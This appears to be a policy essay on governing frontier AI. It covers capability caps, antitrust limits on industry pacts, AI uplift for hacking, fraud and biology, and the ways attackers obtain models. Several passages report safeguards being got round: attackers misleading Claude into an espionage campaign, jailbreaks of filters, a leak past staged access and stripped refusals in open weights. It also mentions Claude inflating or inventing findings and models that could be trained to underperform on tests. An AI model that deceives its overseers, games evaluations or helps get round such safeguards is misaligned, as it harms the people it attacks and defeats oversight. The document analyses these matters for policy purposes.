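All the rules so far let a developer go as fast as it likes if it does the required work, but Gan's common rule limits the pace itself. Aviation has a precedent for this too. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month until its quality improved. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Nobody has a unit for measuring progress in AI that is as good as a count of aircraft.

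On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

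To calculate perplexity, one gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Models really work with pieces of words.) If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. A cap on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, and measures text prediction, which the first stage of training improves.

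Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards success. This stage can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at the limit could continue this training without breaking the agreement. A developer could also deliberately make its model slightly worse at prediction, with little loss to customers.

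These objections seem decisive against a limit based on perplexity alone. They are weaker against a limit based on several measures, including tests of dangerous skills, although a developer could train a model to do badly on those too. Whichever measures are used, someone outside the companies would have to take them, and would need access to unreleased models.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that could do such work, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit funded by the American securities firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines its members, fines them and can expel them. Its authority comes from a statute that requires almost every firm trading securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's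 rules and can overturn its penalties.

A body like this could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could revise its tests faster than a legislature. But it would depend on fees from a handful of powerful members, while FINRA has thousands, so no single firm can threaten its budget. Without a statute behind it, an AI body would resemble the White House Accord, which any company can leave at any time.

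### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Competition law is a serious obstacle to private agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A pact to release weaker models, or to release them later, would restrict what frontier developers compete on.

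The developers' natural defence is that competition makes AI unsafe, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

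The car industry shows why judges are suspicious. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety agreement between AI developers could go wrong in the same way if each promised not to take more precautions than the others.

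Developers may still share information about dangerous flaws and write common tests, provided that this does not become a cover for agreeing on prices or launch dates. They may jointly ask the government for a law that slows all of them. Each may also slow down on its own and watch what its rivals do. American courts generally allow competitors to adjust to each other's conduct if they have no agreement, so the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model could be lawful, but making it work without discussing it would be much harder.

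The companies would be safest with a statute if they wanted to agree on an actual limit. They could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer would not bind customers, who can sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor some agreements between companies for national defence and protects those who carry them out. Courts have exempted much of what financial self-regulators do from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A standards body on Hassabis's model could get similar protection if Congress put an agency in charge of it.

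### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Critics have long suspected that big developers ask for regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more than it hurts them. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, 2% for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 20% for one with $50 million. If the rules also require developers to monitor their users or be able to withdraw a model, publishers of open-weight models cannot comply, because they lose control of the weights when they release them. Customers would then lose the cheap alternatives that keep the leading developers' prices down.

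Current laws mostly avoid the first problem. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and its law places only light duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The compute threshold may even favour cheaper rivals too much. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's law would not have covered the latest models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. It would allow officials to raise its thresholds but not lower them, so dangerous models could fall outside its scope if training becomes more efficient.

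The American disclosure laws also place little burden on open-weight developers, because they require developers to publish documents but not to monitor their users. The FRONTIER Act would treat the release of weights as a reason for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That burden is justified if the model is dangerous, and a harmless model should need only a short assessment. In practice, the burden would depend on whether the assessor compares the model with what people can already download.

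Large companies have not consistently lobbied for heavy rules. According to NYU Stern, industry got audits removed from New York's law, and a fierce technology lobby fought them in Illinois, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such lobbying produces weak rules that the leading companies already meet. These rules may still inconvenience newcomers, but the public loses more, because it gets less protection than the title of the act suggests.

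A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check the rule's details, not to reject it. Altman and Brockman's proposal would restrict the leading companies first and give those behind them time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to suppress small competitors. Letting others catch up also makes the proposal hard to sustain, because Moonshot is only months behind and no American statute or agreement can limit what it trains in China.

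## How much AI has added to attacks so far

Controls on frontier models cost money and delay useful products. They are worthwhile as protection against malicious actors only if attackers can do more with a model than without one.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with the other means available, such as search engines, textbooks and existing tools. A model that provides a dangerous fact gives little uplift if the attacker could have looked it up in five minutes. Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill. A system that finds software flaws as well as a professional hacker may greatly expand what a beginner can do, but only save the professional time.

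### Which step holds the attacker back

Most attacks have several steps and fail if any step fails. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, a 50% chance of getting the materials it needs and a 10% chance of doing the practical work correctly. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Overall chance if AI made this step certain |
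|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 5% |
| Getting materials | 50% | 8% |
| Practical work | 10% | 40% |

Raising a step's chance of success from *p* to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/*p*, so help matters most at the step that usually fails. Even an excellent planning assistant would barely help this group. But modest help at every step compounds. If the three chances rose to 90%, 60% and 20%, the overall chance would be almost 11%.

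Harm also depends on how many attacks people attempt and how bad each success is. A criminal gang with $10,000 to spend on attempts that cost $1,000 each, of which one in ten succeeds, can expect one success. If AI cuts the cost to $100 but halves the success rate, the gang can make 100 attempts and expect five successes, even though no single attack does more harm than before. Harm from hacking and fraud can grow a great deal this way. A single biological attack could kill very many people, so in biology it matters more whether AI enables someone to carry out an attack they previously couldn't.

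### The espionage campaign of 2025

In a forecast for the period to 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks by improving existing methods. It expected AI to help attackers most in gathering information about targets and deceiving people. In a later forecast, for the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would let more states and other groups break into computers.

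Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first detailed account of AI agents doing most of the hacking in an attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group misled Anthropic's model Claude about the purpose of the work and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

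Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that several security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Some doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else did, and others saw little new in an attack built on familiar, freely available tools. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let outsiders recognise the group. It first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. It also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI for defence as well as the model the attackers used.

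These doubts are more about the size of the effect than about whether the campaign happened. Anthropic could see what its customers were typing, and a company gains little from inventing a crime committed with its own product. But the share of the work that AI did doesn't measure uplift. A state-sponsored group already has skilled staff, so having AI do 80 to 90% of the work may mostly have saved them time. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check its results, which used up some of the time saved.

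### The autumn of 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks changed quickly in the second half of 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been repairing flaws at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that, at that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

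Attackers have begun to use agentic frameworks, programs that break a person's goal into steps, carry them out and use the results to choose the next step. Security professionals built these programs to test their clients' defences. Much of the concern is about ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks. In the campaigns that investigators have described, people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

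The NCSC attributed the rise largely to attackers combining these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers therefore did not need the strongest model on the market. The software around the model contributed to the uplift, so tests of a model alone can miss part of it.

The best statistics come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received 2,094 since the start of April, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so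 the daily average rose from about 10 to 52. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true total is higher.

Nobody has established how many of these breaches involved AI. The commission counts breaches whatever their cause, and *Double Trouble* says only that AI is thought to have helped with many of them. The number of reports may also exaggerate the number of attacks, because an attack on one cloud provider can expose many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on a single information service in November that affected about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission had received between April and mid-October. Attacks on providers have also become more frequent, with a private research firm counting 52 breaches in November, up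 from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no victims and gave no count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal civilian networks, said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Such a vague total is hard to compare with earlier years, and investigators will find more AI use when they are looking for it. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that officials attributed most of a recent series of American outages to technical faults rather than attacks.

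Private security firms gave more detail about two campaigns that used ARTEX. Microsoft attributed one to a Chinese state-aligned group, whose AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained powerful access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike described another group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine, fewer than one in 20. A group working by hand might not have attempted most of these targets, but AI agents make it practical to attack many organisations even if few attempts succeed.

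### Faster and cheaper, but not new

British and American officials broadly agree that AI has helped attackers exploit known weaknesses faster. In its post on the marked rise in AI-driven attacks, the NCSC wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. It said the AI frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). CISA likewise found attackers using the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities, but faster and against more organisations at once.

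The officials disagree about who benefits from the tools. The NCSC said a typical attacker could already get everything they offered. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. Both can be right, because they are considering different attackers. The tools make an experienced gang faster and give a beginner skills that would have taken years to learn. The published cases better support the claim about speed, since the best-documented ones involve capable state-linked groups. The alert also mentions thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed about 67,000 people's data, but not how skilled the thieves were.

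Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports figures from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks the flaws attackers use. More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The steady share means that most of the newly discovered flaws have not become attacks, but exploitation may still have grown. If the share applies to each year's flaws, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 (1.4% of 50,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). Some of that increase may come from better detection, and attackers may yet use some of the newest flaws. The figure also does not capture attacks that need no new flaw. If an AI agent finds an access key that somebody forgot to delete, or breaks into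 200 organisations through the same old weakness, the number of exploited flaws hardly changes.

### What the newest models can do in tests

Incident reports describe the models that attackers were using some weeks or months earlier. The best evidence on newer models comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into from start to finish. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these ranges, which simulated a small, weakly defended network.

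AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the NCSC's advice. It has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models nevertheless solved it in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median cost of a success |
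|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes |

All three models came out between July and November 2026, so the score rose from zero to the maximum within a few months. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and wrote their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

Zero Energy has no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users, and it is smaller than most large companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a customer with an ordinary account could not expect the same results. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it thought it possible,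 "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into the networks of some British companies, especially those that neglect basic standards.

A range has no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift directly. But a professional tester would charge far more than the $168 price to break into a company network, so AI removes most of the labour cost of a task like this one, even for an expert.

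Models' cyber capabilities are also improving quickly. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even that trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

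### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to make systems harder to break into, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response to an attack. A software maker can also search its own source code, which outsiders often can't see, and fix flaws before it sells the product, so that attackers can never use them against its customers.

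Large software makers have used AI to find and fix flaws in their products. Horne said in November that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in a month. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the high number.

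Maintainers with less money or time take longer to fix flaws in their software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* summarised a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have fixed others that the ledger doesn't show. But many maintainers are volunteers, and a model can write reports much faster than a volunteer can check them, fix the flaws and make sure the fixes break nothing else.

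A software fix protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it can alert attackers to the flaw. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes the NCSC's advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. The agency now wants organisations to update systems exposed to the internet within hours. A hospital may need longer if it must first check that an update will not disable its equipment, and some old systems receive no updates.

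Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being, because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake usually loses a little money and tries again, but a defender's agent may shut down the company it was supposed to protect. So defenders keep people in the process, and people are slow compared with an intruder who needs less than three hours.

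The current frameworks are noisy, meaning they try many things in quick succession, so defenders who are watching can detect them easily. The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter.

The balance could shift towards defenders once they have cleared the backlog of old flaws, provided that new software contains fewer of them. RUSI, a British defence research institute, published a commentary arguing that if both sides find flaws equally well, the advantage will come from what people still do better than AI. Its examples include work that combines computers with physical equipment, and the use of insiders. This forecast is plausible for well-run organisations but less reassuring for those that don't install fixes, which may account for most of the victims in the next few years.

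### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud depends on deceiving people, one of the two areas where the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most from the start. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested how many of 101 volunteers would click on a link in an email. Of those sent ordinary junk email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent personalised emails written by human experts and 54% of those sent personalised emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself.

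Each group had only about 25 people, so there could be a fair-sized difference despite the equal scores. The result is still a clear example of how uplift depends on what the AI is compared with. The AI's emails scored no better than an expert's, but it could write thousands of them for someone who had no expertise and could not afford to hire an expert.

Using AI to imitate a voice or a face makes some frauds more damaging as well as cheaper to commit. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. One case doesn't show how common such frauds are. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, the first to count AI separately, lists more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million.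 That is roughly 4% of the almost $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime.

The 4% figure could be much too low, since victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message. It also does not measure how much AI added to the losses, because many of the fraudsters would have stolen some of the money without AI.

### The biology trial and its limits

AI's contribution to biological attacks is harder to measure than its contribution to hacking, because biological attacks are rare and no responsible researcher would stage one. The most informative evidence comes from randomised trials in which people do harmless tasks that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

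Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Between June and August 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented a demanding virology procedure. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all of the core tasks.

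Only 5.2% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or about four people against five. The difference was not statistically significant. Differences on individual tasks were not significant either, though the group with AI did better on four of the five, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps within each task. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat, had no effect or more than doubled it.

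So few participants completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed it about 70% of the time. The null result shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but they could still have helped a few.

The trial also tested only beginners, so it reveals little about uplift for a trained biologist. It covered one stage of an attack, and participants already had the laboratory and supplies that a malicious actor would have to obtain without attracting attention. Above all, it used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times.

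Results are very different for written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biological questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts with only the internet were also tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of them.

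In the three-step attack, AI seems to have improved planning far more than practical work. That is reassuring as long as practical work remains the bottleneck, but less so in the case of people who already have the practical skills and lack a plan, such as a laboratory technician with no training in research.

Developers' judgements in 2026 are more cautious than the laboratory trial. In its September system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI first applied its equivalent of the lower threshold to a model in July 2025, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

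The decisions about the lower thresholds were precautionary and did not measure uplift. The finding about Mythos 5.2 is about the model's abilities, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that finding. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Skill, materials and intent, or the age of the evidence

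Sceptics of catastrophic misuse can point out that a lack of information was seldom what stopped people from building biological weapons. An attacker also needs hands-on skill, materials that suppliers monitor, and the wish to kill on a large scale, which few people have. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still found such weapons very difficult. AI is also unlikely to create many new attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that it will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. On this reading, one would expect attacks like those of autumn 2026, in which people who were already hacking did more of it.

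The opposing view is that evidence about past models goes out of date before anyone can use it. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. In cybersecurity, officials who saw no rise in attacks in September reported a marked one in November, so a sceptic who expected the September evidence to hold would have been wrong within two months. One OpenAI model also failed every attempt at a cyber range that its successors were able to complete.

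For cyberattacks, the second view is more convincing. A lack of skill and labour limited attackers, and software can supply both. The sceptics are still right that no published case has been a catastrophe, and that most victims could have protected themselves with ordinary security measures.

The sceptics' position is stronger for biology, because a model cannot handle glassware or buy restricted materials, and a fast rise in hacking ability does not imply an equal rise in the ability to teach laboratory technique. But their best evidence is a trial of novices using models that are now well over a year old. Even that trial found hints of a modest benefit, and no comparable result has been published for the models of late 2026. The large gains on written tasks are also a reason to expect laboratory results to improve, since people who make fewer planning mistakes have more time to practise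 the laboratory work.

Repeating the trial with current models would help, although newer models would be out by the time the results were published. The comparison group is also changing. Search engines now include AI answers and anyone can download an open-weight model, so "the other means available" already include a good deal of AI. A developer can compare each new model with what is already on the market and truthfully report only a small uplift every time. If each of ten successive models increased what an attacker could do by 10%, no single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply it by 2.6.

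## How malicious actors obtain AI systems, and the controls on each route

An attacker can get a capable AI system by opening an account with a company that runs one, downloading an open-weight model, stealing the weights of a closed model, acting as an insider at a developer, or training a new model. Most will take the easiest route that gives them what they need, so the value of blocking one route depends on how hard the others are. For example, securing a developer's servers does not stop attackers from downloading a free model that is almost as good.

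### Accounts on a hosted service

The simplest way for an attacker to use a frontier model is to pay for it. The attacker needs an account and a request that the model will answer. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can check and refuse requests, keep records and close the account.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. The classifiers also check for distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model.

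The filters have to be broad, because someone repairing a program and someone attacking it ask many of the same questions. Anthropic set them cautiously, and at launch they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because attackers are rare, even a low rate affects mostly honest users. If one session in 100,000 is malicious and 5,000 trigger the filters, at least 4,999 of those 5,000 belong to honest users. The filters also affect some users more than others. Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a biologist could lose access to the stronger one for much of the working day, while a novelist might never notice the filters.

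Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can spread a task over many requests that each look harmless, and staff can spot the pattern only if the earlier requests still exist. The company promised not to train models on this data and to log each time a person views it. A law firm that sends confidential client information to these models must still accept that Anthropic will hold it for 30 days.

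Filters fail when someone finds a jailbreak. Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no developer can probably make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks at present. The company tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find, and to notice successful ones quickly.

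The main issue in the government's 18-day ban on Fable 5 was whether the model's filters were good enough. Anthropic had judged the same model without filters too dangerous for the public. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* concludes that if users can easily get past the filters, the public has the dangerous model. That is true only if the jailbreak is broad. Anthropic said the method it had seen was narrow, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic then planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

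Developers can also check who their customers are, much as banks do, by asking for proof of identity, a registered company and an explanation of their work. These checks make false accounts more expensive, but they exclude people with good reasons for anonymity and burden students and small firms most. They fail when the account holder is not the real user, as with the illegal resellers who supplied some of the attackers in autumn 2026. They also fail when the customer lies well, as the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the June ban means that developers may need to check their users' nationality as well. That would cut off honest foreign researchers, and a spy could evade the check by paying a local citizen to open the account.

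### Staged access and Claude Mythos

Staged access means giving a model first to vetted users and only later, or never, to the public. Anthropic chose it in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

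Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Even if he was right, early results suggest that the danger was real. Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Anthropic found one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

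Anthropic then widened access in steps. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, with its filters, to the public and gave the vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model without the filters on hacking. OpenAI uses a similar system for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

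In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). By November, when Mythos 5.2 appeared, TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed three ways to get access: a verification programme for security work, another for the life sciences, and the security product for large customers. At the end of that month, Anthropic extended access to vetted American government teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

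The price also fell, from $125 per million tokens of output in April (a token is a word or part of one) to $40 in November, the same as for the filtered model. Price therefore no longer keeps many defenders out, but the vetting does. Large software makers got access first, while small companies facing the same attackers had to wait. Firms that do ordinary software work still cannot apply.

A handful of people in a private online chat got around the staged access to Anthropic's model Mythos on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that had leaked earlier. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, thought a leak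 was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must have got in already, but this was a guess based on how easily the group had done it.

The leak gave the group access to the model but not to its weights, so Anthropic could still monitor the group and cut it off. Anthropic had apparently done neither when the story appeared about two weeks later. A list of approved users protects the public only if someone checks that the people using the model are on it.

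### Open-weight models

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model needs no account and works unobserved. The main expense is hardware. The largest open models need a rack of specialised chips, but smaller ones run on a good desktop computer.

The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small team with the weights can undo such training cheaply. Some developers never add it. The French company Mistral released some of its weights without safeguards so that users could develop their own. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users in about a day, but a developer cannot correct a mistake in weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

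Progress in making models do what people want does not protect against malicious actors who obtain a model, because a model with its refusals removed follows their instructions. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system serves, and recommends limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

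A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to apply any controls beforehand. It can test the model with its refusals removed, as an attacker would use it. It can sell access first, as Moonshot did with Kimi, and use the time to look for misuse. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text related to biological threats, and the resulting models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But a user can still supply the missing facts in a request, and the method suits specialised knowledge better than hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

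The case for openness is still strong. Bernardi and colleagues list faster innovation, less market concentration, more outside scrutiny and a wider spread of decision-making power among its benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier. A researcher can study the model's weights as well as its answers, and can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, even if its developer has stopped selling it.

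The June ban on Fable 5 gave supporters of open weights their best example. With a single letter, an official forced a company to switch off a product for customers worldwide. No official could have done this to a model that people already had on their own machines. People who worry about governments or a few companies controlling such an important technology have good reason to want some capable models outside that control, but anyone trying to stop an attack would be unable to control those models either.

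Open models have also already done harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite fake sexual images of real people and images of child abuse, and the attackers of autumn 2026 used cheap open models for hacking. These harms are serious, but so far society can still respond and recover. For most models, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the harms, particularly where something similar is already free to download. For a model that could give real help with a pandemic weapon, what matters most is that release can't be undone, so the developer would have to be right the first time. Rules based on what each model can do therefore make more sense than a general policy for or against open weights.

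### The time limit on controls

Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The first figure covers overall ability and the second covers cybersecurity as a whole, so a particular dangerous skill could spread earlier or later than either suggests.

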